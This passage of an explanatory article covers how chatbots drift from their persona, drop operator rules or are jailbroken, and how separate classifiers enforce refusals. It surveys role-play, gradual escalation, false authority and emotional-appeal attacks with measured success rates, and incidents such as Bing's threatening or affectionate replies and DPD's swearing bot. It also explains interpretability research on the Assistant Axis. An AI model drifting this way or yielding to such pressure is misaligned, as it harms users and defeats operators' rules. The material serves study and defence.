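# Persona shifts and dropped safety instructions in chatbots under adversarial conversation, and refusal by a separate classifier

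## How a deployed chatbot gets its character and its rules

A chatbot answers typed messages with text from a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to predict how a text continues. Companies use chatbots for purposes such as customer support, tutoring and companionship. Most of these companies rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and adapt it with written instructions. The company or person who deploys the chatbot is called the operator. The operator's instructions, called the system prompt, come before the conversation and set the chatbot's role and rules.

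A chatbot's general character, including its habit of refusing dangerous requests, comes from training, while the rules specific to its deployment come from the system prompt. Users can sometimes persuade a chatbot to abandon either. For example, a pharmacy chain might give its support chatbot a system prompt with three rules: stay polite, keep to pharmacy matters, and never give personal dosing advice. Whether the chatbot keeps following those rules depends first on how the model learned to behave like an assistant.

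### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers begin with pre-training, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in books, code, news articles and forum threads. What comes next often depends on who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which an ex-colleague asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to reflect what each of them wants and knows. The same is true of a politician's speech or an argument on a forum, so a network that predicts such texts well can write as many different characters, much as a novelist can.

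Researchers call these characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because their values stay the same and the situation explains the difference in tone. By this definition, a chatbot that softens its tone for an upset customer has not changed persona.

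A base model, which has only been pre-trained, has no settled persona and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this by comparing how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

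That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with good answers. In preference fine-tuning, they adjust it towards the kinds of answer people prefer when comparing two. An early use of this method was to make models harmless as well as helpful. The newest method rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Developers also use post-training to shape personality. With Claude 3, Anthropic added "character training" to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

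The result is a model whose default persona is a helpful assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one character from the many that the model can already play, while the underlying network continues to predict text. They note that developers could turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant just by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. They are unsure how complete this account is, including whether a model might have goals separate from the character's. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, conclude from experiments on three models that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona, leaving the other characters available.

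### One request through the system

The model behind a chatbot typically keeps no record of a conversation between replies. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless by default, which means that the operator's software sends the full conversation history with each request. If a customer asks the pharmacy chatbot about opening hours and then asks whether a prescription is ready, the software sends the second question along with the system prompt, the first question and its answer.

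A small piece of code called a chat template then joins these parts. The text becomes a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Between the messages, the template inserts special tokens as role markers to show whether each message comes from the system, the user or the assistant. In the format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models (OpenAI, 2025), token 200006 opens a message, the name of the role follows, token 200008 marks the start of the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The input ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant". The model predicts the next token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a stop token. The answer the customer reads is therefore a continuation of the entire sequence, not just of the latest message.

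Developers name the roles differently. In OpenAI's format, the operator's system prompt goes into a "developer" message, which ranks above anything from the user and below a "system" message that states the model's identity and the date. Models learn this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in training, and the role markers do not enforce it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can pass a user's input to a database in a form that the database engine can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. It receives the pharmacy's rule on dosing and a customer's argument against that rule in one sequence, with different labels.

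### Activations and directions

The model processes tokens through a stack of layers to produce a reply. At every layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations, and the next layer updates each list using the lists of the tokens before it. A sentence in the system prompt can therefore affect a word of the reply hundreds of tokens later. In large models each list contains thousands of numbers. A direction is a particular combination of those numbers, and researchers have found directions that track traits of the reply, including its persona.

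Three numbers are enough to show the method. Imagine that a researcher records activations at one layer while a model answers as its default assistant, and that they average (4, 5, 2). When the model answers as other characters, they average (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (3, 4, 0). Dividing by the length of that list, which is 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find where a new reply lies along this direction, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The sum is the projection. For a reply with activations (4, 3, 7) it is

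0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 7 = 4.8

Twenty messages later the activations are (2, 2, −1), and the projection is 2.8. On this scale the assistant average is 6.4 and the average of the other characters is 1.4, so the chatbot has moved most of the way towards the others. The third number, which might reflect the topic, for example, changed more than either of the first two, but this didn't affect the projection because the third number has zero weight in the direction.

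The arithmetic also works in reverse. Adding twice the direction to the later activations gives (3.2, 3.6, −1), which brings the projection back to 4.8. Researchers call this steering and use it to check that a direction influences what the model writes, rather than only correlating with it. Lu and colleagues built their Assistant Axis by the same kind of subtraction, after averaging activations over all the tokens of each reply.

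### Drift, override and jailbreak

People often say that a chatbot "broke" when any of three separate things has happened. One is persona drift, in which the chatbot moves away from its intended persona during a conversation, whether or not anybody meant to cause it. For example, a customer who is anxious about a new blood pressure tablet writes to a pharmacy chatbot for hours, and by the end the chatbot is writing as an old friend who once took the same tablets. It has lost its intended persona but still follows its three rules, which are to be polite, keep to pharmacy matters and give no dosing advice.

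An instruction override is a reply that follows a user's message over a conflicting rule in the system prompt. Suppose another customer asks for a job application letter and insists that the limit on topics does not apply. The chatbot writes the letter in its usual courteous voice, so there is no drift. Job letters are harmless and the model was not trained to refuse them, so only the operator's rule has failed. Security specialists would classify this as prompt injection. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers attacks that exploit the combining of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party.

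A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it was trained or instructed to refuse. If only the instructions forbid the answer, a successful jailbreak is also an instruction override. A jailbreak can also get past a refusal that comes only from training. For example, someone disguises a request for a way to make an illegal drug from cold medicine, and the pharmacy's chatbot supplies it in its usual polite tone. None of the pharmacy's three rules mentions making drugs, and the subject is arguably a pharmacy matter, so the jailbreak may not override any instruction. The same input might work on a model with no system prompt, which has no rules to override.

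The three can combine. For example, a user can coax a chatbot into a new character and then get dosing advice from it that the assistant would have withheld. But an experiment that measures one of the three is weak evidence about the other two, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

### A rule in text and a refusal in code

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) represents a chatbot's reply as r = f(s, u), where f is the model, s the system prompt and u the user's message. Including the earlier turns h gives r = f(s, h, u). The pharmacy's ban on dosing advice is a few words inside s. It can affect the reply only through whatever f computes from the whole input, and nothing outside f checks the result. A rule of this kind is a soft rule. OpenAI describes the same limit for formatting instructions, which influence gpt-oss models but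 do not guarantee the desired output format. Developers who need that guarantee have to write code that restricts which tokens the model may produce.

A pre-call classifier is a separate model or program, outside f, that reads the user's input before the chatbot model runs and outputs a verdict, often a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold and sends a preset refusal if the score is high enough. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service with this kind of input check. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when the check blocks an input, the customer receives a configured message, and the service discards the model's inference and does not charge for it. If the input passes, the service checks the model's response separately and can replace that too.

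A customer tells the pharmacy chatbot that she weighs 50 kilos and has weak kidneys, and asks how much ibuprofen she can take tonight. With only the soft rule in place, her question is added to the sequence and the model generates a reply, probably declining and suggesting a pharmacist. If she has spent twenty messages explaining why her case is an exception, those messages are in the sequence too. With a pre-call classifier, her message might score 0.93 against a threshold of 0.8, and the code would send her the pharmacist's telephone number. The chatbot model has no part in that decision, so persuading it wouldn't help her. She would have to word the question so that the classifier scores it lower.

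An input classifier can enforce only one of the other two rules. It can screen out messages that have nothing to do with pharmacy, but it cannot keep the chatbot polite, because it checks the user's message before the chatbot has replied. The operator can rely on the soft rule for politeness, or use an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the input that led to it.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, advises operators not to use the system prompt as a security control and to enforce critical rules in systems outside the model. This advice is sound, but it guarantees only that the code will act on a decision about whether a message breaks a rule. Another trained model usually makes that decision, and it can miss a dosing question in unfamiliar wording or block a customer who asks what dose the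 leaflet gives for adults.

### Counting the two kinds of error

Researchers measure these errors with two rates, which *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) defines in the usual way. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the defence refuses. If 12 of 200 adversarial attempts obtain dosing advice from the pharmacy chatbot, the attack success rate is 6%. If the classifier refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless questions, the false positive rate is 2%, and a chain that receives 5,000 harmless questions a day refuses about 100 of them. Either rate alone can mislead. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but a false positive rate of 100%.

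An attack that gets past a filter can still fail, because the model may refuse or give a useless answer, so a person or a program has to grade the reply. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the automatic grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Treating those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

Abdulkadir's small study reports how often a classifier flagged replies to harmless prompts as harmful, and uses this as a proxy for excessive refusal. The figure was 42% even with no filter or safety wording to block anything, so it cannot serve as a false positive rate. As Abdulkadir acknowledges, the same classifier was both filter and judge. Any harm it missed was therefore also left out of the attack success rate.

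## How conversations lead chatbots to break character or drop rules

A customer of the pharmacy chatbot can only add text to the conversation; she cannot retrain the model or edit its system prompt. Any attempt to talk the chatbot out of its character or its rules therefore works by changing the input that the model continues. Conversational pressure can be divided into six kinds, although real conversations often mix them. Several can also come from a customer who is upset or curious and does not intend to manipulate the chatbot.

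### Six kinds of pressure

The most direct way to get a chatbot to break character or drop its rules is to ask it to play another character. The user's message describes a speaker who is not the assistant, so the model has two descriptions of who is writing the reply. This usually causes persona drift, which can lead to a jailbreak if the new character would answer questions that the assistant refuses. *Persistent Personas* (2025) compared models playing an assigned persona with the same models playing none. At the start of a conversation, the models with a persona were more likely to comply with harmful requests and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Later in the conversations, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without a persona.

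In gradual escalation, each message asks for a little more than the last. No single message looks alarming, and the model has already answered a series of similar requests before it gets the newest one. This mostly leads to jailbreaks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) split harmful single-message tasks across several turns, which raised the attack success rate by 16% on average across open and closed models. They tested agents (models that can operate software tools), so the figure may not apply to a chatbot that only writes text.

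A user can also claim to be the chatbot's developer, a manager at the company or a professional with a legitimate need. The role markers still label the message as the user's, but the model cannot check who is typing. A claim to speak for the operator competes with the system prompt and tends to cause an instruction override. A claim of professional need is more likely to cause a jailbreak, because a question about drug doses that looks risky from a stranger can be reasonable from a nurse. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes an automated attack that combines a professional role with a growing conversation history and keeps the same role on every turn. The attack's parts are removable so that researchers can measure what each contributes.

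In an emotional appeal, the user describes personal circumstances such as fear, pain or loneliness. The chatbot may start acting as a confidant instead of an assistant, or it may give a forbidden answer because the need seems real. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from tests of chatbots that store facts about their users. In two such systems, adding a profile of the user raised the attack success rate by about 7% beyond the effect of stored memories alone. The increases were largest for self-harm and medical advice. According to the paper, this happens because personal background makes a harmful request look legitimate. However, the chatbots drew this background from storage, so the result does not show how well an emotional appeal typed during the conversation would work.

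Other users press a chatbot about its own nature, asking what it feels or secretly wants. As the conversation fills with talk of an inner life, a plausible next reply may be that of a character who has one. Lu and colleagues measured how this topic, among others, affects persona drift. Such drift need not break any rule, unless the operator has written one about the subject.

Finally, a user can point out that the chatbot has already answered a similar question and treat that answer as precedent. The chatbot's earlier replies are in its input, under the assistant's role marker. A reply that breaks a rule probably works like the sample conversations that could turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant, except that it shows the assistant breaking the rule. The likely failure is a repeated instruction override. Once the pharmacy chatbot has told a customer one dose, it may give the next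 more readily, even if the customer never mentions the first.

### Bing and the five-turn limit

Microsoft previewed a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days journalists were publishing its stranger replies. Prakash (2023) cites a *Washington Post* exchange in which the user asked several questions and then said they were a journalist, and the chatbot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry". According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a *New York Times* reporter discussed psychology with the chatbot and asked about its inner desires. The chatbot told him that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. When a reporter at *The Verge* asked for gossip about Microsoft, it claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams.

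These are cases of persona drift. The *New York Times* reporter asked about inner desires but did not ask for a declaration of love. The *Washington Post* exchange involved even less provocation, since the angry reply came after the user stated their profession.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft believed this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The post gave no test of either explanation. It said that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

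In a later post, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the earlier context cleared. Code outside the model enforced the limit. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

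Microsoft later raised the limit in steps and, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported, eventually allowed 15 turns. Microsoft had initially described problems at that length, so by then it was presumably relying on other changes or accepting some of the risk.

### A car dealer and a delivery company

In December 2023, people tried to embarrass the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to Chris White, a software engineer who noticed while looking at cars that the chatbot ran on ChatGPT. To see how general it was, he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. After his screenshots spread, other users tried their own tricks, and one got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar. Fullpath, the chatbot's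 supplier, shut it down on that dealer's site.

White hardly pressured the chatbot; he only raised an unexpected subject. If the system prompt told the chatbot to keep to cars, getting his program from it was an instruction override. In logs that Business Insider reviewed, the chatbot often insisted on discussing only cars, which suggests that it had such a rule. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that users had spent hours trying and that far more attempts failed than succeeded. He gave no technical reason for the successes, saying only that anyone who wants silly tricks from a chatbot can get them.

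A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, found its support chatbot useless for his queries and began to play with it. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that the chatbot swore, called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, and criticised the company in a poem and a haiku. One post about the exchange had 800,000 views in a day.

Beauchamp provoked the chatbot deliberately, but DPD also attributed its behavior to an error that occurred after a system update the day before. The company said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that it had disabled the AI element after the error. The update may have removed a restriction that would otherwise have blocked Beauchamp's requests, but DPD did not specify in its statement what had changed.

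A chatbot can give an embarrassing reply without losing its persona or dropping a rule. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, though no such policy existed. Moffatt had not pressured the chatbot, and it was still in its intended role. He sued and won, as the University of Sydney (2026) recounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the company responsible for its output.

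### Long conversations with people in distress

The most serious cases involve people who are not trying to make the chatbot break its rules. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) responded to reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

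OpenAI develops and operates ChatGPT, so it is well placed to know, and the admission was against its own interest. But it gave no figure for how often this happens or after how many messages. It also did not separate the effect of length alone from the effect of what people write in long conversations, which may include emotional appeals and references to earlier replies. OpenAI also reported that some unsafe content got past the classifiers meant to block it, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

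OpenAI later said an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Those conversations were selected for testing, so the figure does not give the failure rate among ordinary users. In May 2026, the company was still working on the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to help the model detect risk that emerges gradually.

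### Cases from 2026

In the best-documented case of 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support chatbot for Instagram, which helps people who are locked out of their accounts, to take over other people's accounts. This turned out not to be a failure of persona or instructions. The Decoder reported that the campaign ran for nearly seven weeks and compromised at least 20,225 accounts, numbers that come from a notification Meta filed with the attorney general of Maine.

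The attack was deliberate. In a letter quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Meta said that the AI tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug elsewhere in the code. Because of that bug, the system did not compare the email address given in a password request with the one on the account. If that is right, the attackers did not need to persuade the model of anything, and the remedy was code that compares the two addresses. A thief's request could look the same as the owner's, so a firmer persona or a classifier reading the message would have been little help.

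In a stranger case, the AI agent of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths rambled about its mother. The University of Sydney grouped this with the DPD incident as another example of a customer-facing system misbehaving. It looks like persona drift, but the replies alone can't confirm that, because an operator can give a chatbot an invented family in its instructions or scripted answers. In that case, talking about a mother would be part of the intended persona, even if that persona was a poor choice.

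Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, warned in October that manipulative prompts could help stalkers spy on their victims.

### A pilot with 27 conversations

Unlike incidents, experiments can vary one thing at a time. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a chatbot comes to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs over twelve turns. The researchers created nine simulated users and ran each through three conversations, 27 in all. In one, they intervened periodically to bring the model back to what is supported, a method called periodic grounding. In another, they set up a safety-minded persona once. The third had no intervention.

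Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, then rated how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. The judges received "prompt-masked" transcripts, from which the researchers had removed the system messages, intervention prompts and reasoning so that they would not see which policy was in force.

Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers took the difference for each of the nine simulated users and considered all 2⁹ = 512 ways of giving the differences plus or minus signs. The reported p-value of 0.0078 is 4/512, so only four of these ways produce an average difference at least as large as the real one in either direction. If grounding had improved the score for all nine users, only two would have done so (all plus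 and all minus), and the p-value would have been 0.0039. Grounding therefore made no difference, or made things worse, for at least one user.

The comparison between the two interventions matters more for an operator writing a system prompt. Grounding scored only 0.03 points lower than the one-time persona (interval −0.20 to 0.18). The pilot gives no sign that repeated reminders work better than a single instruction at the start, though nine users are too few to rule out a modest difference. An exploratory comparison suggested that the one-time persona also did better than no intervention.

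The masking was incomplete. A simple classifier given only the masked replies identified the policy in 15 of 27 conversations (55.6%), where guessing would get 9. The judges might have scored the same differences in style instead of the endorsement of beliefs. Each conversation also received a single score, so the results do not show at which turn a chatbot began to go along with the user. Liu and colleagues' abstract also appears under a second title, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, which is not a replication.

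Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a larger project on chatbots and delusional users, tried to bring them closer to real users by basing 30 simulated users on 40 published sources about real cases, including court filings and clinical reports. A co-author with doctoral training in clinical psychology judged the profiles plausible. This method makes the users' histories more realistic, but a model still writes their messages.

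### What incidents cannot show

News reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they show successful attempts without giving the total number of attempts. Five viral screenshots might come from 10 attempts or from 1,000, which would be success rates of 50% and 0.5%. Fullpath had the logs to work this out for its chatbot, but Horwitz described them only in general terms. Reports also favour failures that are funny and easy to recognise, such as a chatbot swearing, over errors a customer may never notice, such as a wrong dose given in a polite tone.

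It is also hard to tell from a screenshot why a chatbot misbehaved, because the screenshot leaves out much of the input. Readers of Beauchamp's posts could see his messages and the replies, but not the system prompt or the update that DPD blamed. Even Microsoft, which had the full records, offered two explanations for Bing's behaviour without saying how much each contributed. Repeating the same conversation with one element changed would help to separate the possible causes.

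The same gap makes it hard to judge a defence after the fact. Microsoft limited session length for all its preview users at once, which left no group without the limit for comparison. At the Chevrolet dealer, a pre-call classifier could plausibly have refused White's request for a computer program, since it had nothing to do with cars. Beauchamp's first complaints would have been harder to screen, because frustrated customers with missing parcels are the people a delivery company's chatbot is there to help. A classifier strict enough to stop him might have turned many of them away.

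## How a persona is represented inside a model and what moves it

Public incidents rarely reveal why a chatbot changed character. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can run the conversation themselves and record the model's activations for every reply. Lu and colleagues did this in January 2026 with Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first needed to map the characters each model can play, so that they could locate the default assistant among them and measure how far a given reply was from it.

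### A map of 275 characters

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. They prepared five system prompts for each role and a set of 240 questions, shared by all roles, that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question gives 1,200 responses per role. The models also answered the questions as themselves, either with no system prompt or with one telling them to behave normally.

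A model told to be a ghost does not always take on the role, so the researchers had another model judge whether each response took it on fully, took it on while still identifying as an AI, or did not take it on. They grouped each role's full and partial performances separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. For each remaining group, they averaged the activations at a layer halfway through the model over all the tokens of the replies. Because every role answered the same questions, the averages mostly reflect the character rather than the topic of any one question. Each average is a role vector, which represents, for example, the model fully playing a robot. One role could produce two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463.

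Principal component analysis then finds the main ways in which the vectors differ. It treats each vector as a point. The first component is the direction along which the points are most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

As an example with two numbers per role, suppose the consultant averages (5, 4), the reviewer (4, 5), the bard (1, 0) and the ghost (0, 1). The mean of all four is (2.5, 2.5), and subtracting it leaves (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5), (−1.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, −1.5). These points spread most along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), where the consultant and the reviewer are both at about 2.8 and the bard and the ghost are both at about −2.8. This direction accounts for 94% of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The calculation doesn't use any information about which roles resemble an assistant,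 so a researcher has to work out what the direction means by looking at the roles at each end.

In the real models, the first few components captured most of the differences between several hundred character vectors. The first four explained 70% of the variance in Gemma, the first eight in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama.

### The Assistant Axis

In all three models, the first component ran from sober professional roles, such as evaluator, reviewer and analyst, to characters such as the bard, the trickster and the ghost. The roles' positions along this component closely matched across models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. The other components differed more. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

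The roles at the two ends of the first component suggest that it measures resemblance to the default assistant. The default assistant's responses, which were not among the role vectors in the analysis, provide stronger evidence. On a scale where the two most extreme roles lie at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

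For their later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the direction by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average of the role vectors for fully played roles

A reply's position is its projection onto this axis, and a higher position is closer to the default. The axis and the first component point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The angle between them was therefore less than 45 degrees, which is small in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

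The subtraction is also safer to use on a new model, because it always compares the default assistant with other characters, while a first component may measure something else. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default assistant did not lie at either end of that component.

To check that the axis influences character, the researchers steered the models along it. They gave Qwen a system prompt to act as a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as a human software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose, regardless of the role the model was given.

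Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. The researchers steered base models, which have had no post-training, as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to tell one mind from another in language models, also takes this as a sign that the axis inherits structure from pre-training. That fits Marks and colleagues' account of post-training.

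### Which conversations move a model

To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers simulated conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, making 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one model's quirks affected the results. The models under test had no system prompt.

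Coding conversations stayed near the default throughout, and writing conversations mostly did too. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well towards the other end, even though no simulated user was attempting a jailbreak. This happened whichever model played the user. Gemma drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices, and Llama moved furthest in philosophical discussions.

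The researchers then grouped the user messages by meaning. Requests for a checklist, technical questions, edits to a draft and practical how-to questions went with positions near the default. Four kinds of message went with positions far from it:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- asking it to describe what an experience feels like
- requesting a specific authorial voice
- disclosing something emotionally painful.

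If the pharmacy chatbot behaves like these models, it will tend to stay in character when a customer asks about opening hours and drift out of it when an anxious customer describes a sleepless night.

Messages can also move a model back toward its default assistant persona. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it started far from that default. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, which required an invented life story, and closer when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, it was back in the assistant's range.

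However, the simulated users were told that the purpose of the conversation was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. Some of their profiles were also unusual, such as a media artist who treats conversations with chatbots as collaborative world-building. The same instructions applied to the coding conversations, where the models hardly drifted, so the difference between domains is better supported than the amount of drift. The models also had no system prompt, while an operator's chatbot has one.

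### What the latest message predicts

Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, said in its summary of the result that emotional and philosophical conversations caused models to "steadily drift" from the assistant persona. This could suggest that each message pushes the model a little further away.

Lu and colleagues used regression to examine the effect of single messages. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They fitted one formula to predict the position of the next reply from the embedding, and another to predict how far that position had changed since the previous reply. R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

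A message can predict where the model ends up but not how far it moves, because the change also depends on where the model started, and the message contains little information about that. Suppose that a message about loneliness tends to produce a reply at position 3. If the previous reply was at 6, the change is −3, and if it was at 2, the change is +1.

R² for the change is low partly for arithmetic reasons. Even if successive messages were unrelated, it would be only about half of R² for the position, because the change also includes all the variation in the previous reply. In real conversations, successive messages tend to be alike, which lowers it further. For example, ten sad messages in a row can produce ten low positions with hardly any change between them.

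The high figure for position also needs caution. The messages came from all four domains, and an embedding easily distinguishes a question about code from a confession, so some of the predictive power must come from telling the domains apart. The formula might do much worse at predicting changes in position within a single therapy-like conversation.

Even so, the content of the user's latest message matters a great deal, and the regression is evidence against a model's character wearing down at a steady rate whatever the user writes. The broker conversation shows that a few ordinary requests can reverse the drift.

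Gradual manipulation can still do harm, because each message depends on the conversation so far. One message associated with drift accused the model of still hedging, which makes sense only if the model had already hedged. Similarly, a customer is unlikely to open a conversation with the pharmacy chatbot by thanking it for being her only friend, but she might write that after it has sounded like a friend for an hour. Gradual escalation may work largely by making such messages natural. The earlier turns can also change how the model responds to the same words. The regression does not measure this effect, because that requires sending an identical message after different conversations.

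### The same question after different conversations

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a design close to this one in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. They gave 25 open-source models two personality questionnaires written for people, one with 44 items on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and one with 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5, one at a time within a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this with 250 random orders of the questions. They removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, so any difference between runs came from the order, and therefore from the earlier questions and answers in the input.

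Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3. For scale, a model that answers a question with 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question. In a second comparison, which used reworded questions, including the earlier conversation made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters but less variable in the four larger models.

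Tosato and colleagues show that harmless earlier text can change a model's answer to an identical question. They suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, which is a strong conclusion to draw from questionnaires. They acknowledge that a model's description of itself may not match how it behaves, and that nobody has properly validated these tests for language models. A model that moves from 4 to 3 on an item about being talkative may still be the same helpful assistant.

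Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextEcho* with 57 long, real working sessions with AI agents, most of them on software, collected from 29 volunteers. At chosen points they copied the conversation and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. For example, a model that replied after filler that it has no preferences might choose Python after the real session.

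In the main comparison of 23 models on one session, real history lowered the score by at least 0.3 points in 17 models. Earlier conversation can therefore matter even when the latest message is the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the effect after one step of the session and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 did not clearly show it within 1,500 steps. The effect did not build up over time. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions had about the same effect, so the effect depended on the kind of material in the input, not the particular sequence of events.

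The size of the effect is much less certain. Across all the sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 points according to the main judge, but the averages from five different judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The gap also varied widely among newer models in tests added in September 2026, from almost none for GPT-6 to 0.16 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

The two experiments measured different replies, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the stability of coding conversations on the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues recorded answers to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question, which could reveal a difference that a request to fix a bug would hide. Naming a favourite language is also a mild departure from the assistant's usual manner. When asked directly what they were, the models nearly always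 still answered as an AI assistant.

### Three harmful conversations

Drift can be much more serious when the user is vulnerable. Lu and colleagues describe three simulated conversations in which a model drifted from the assistant persona and gave replies that could have harmed a real person.

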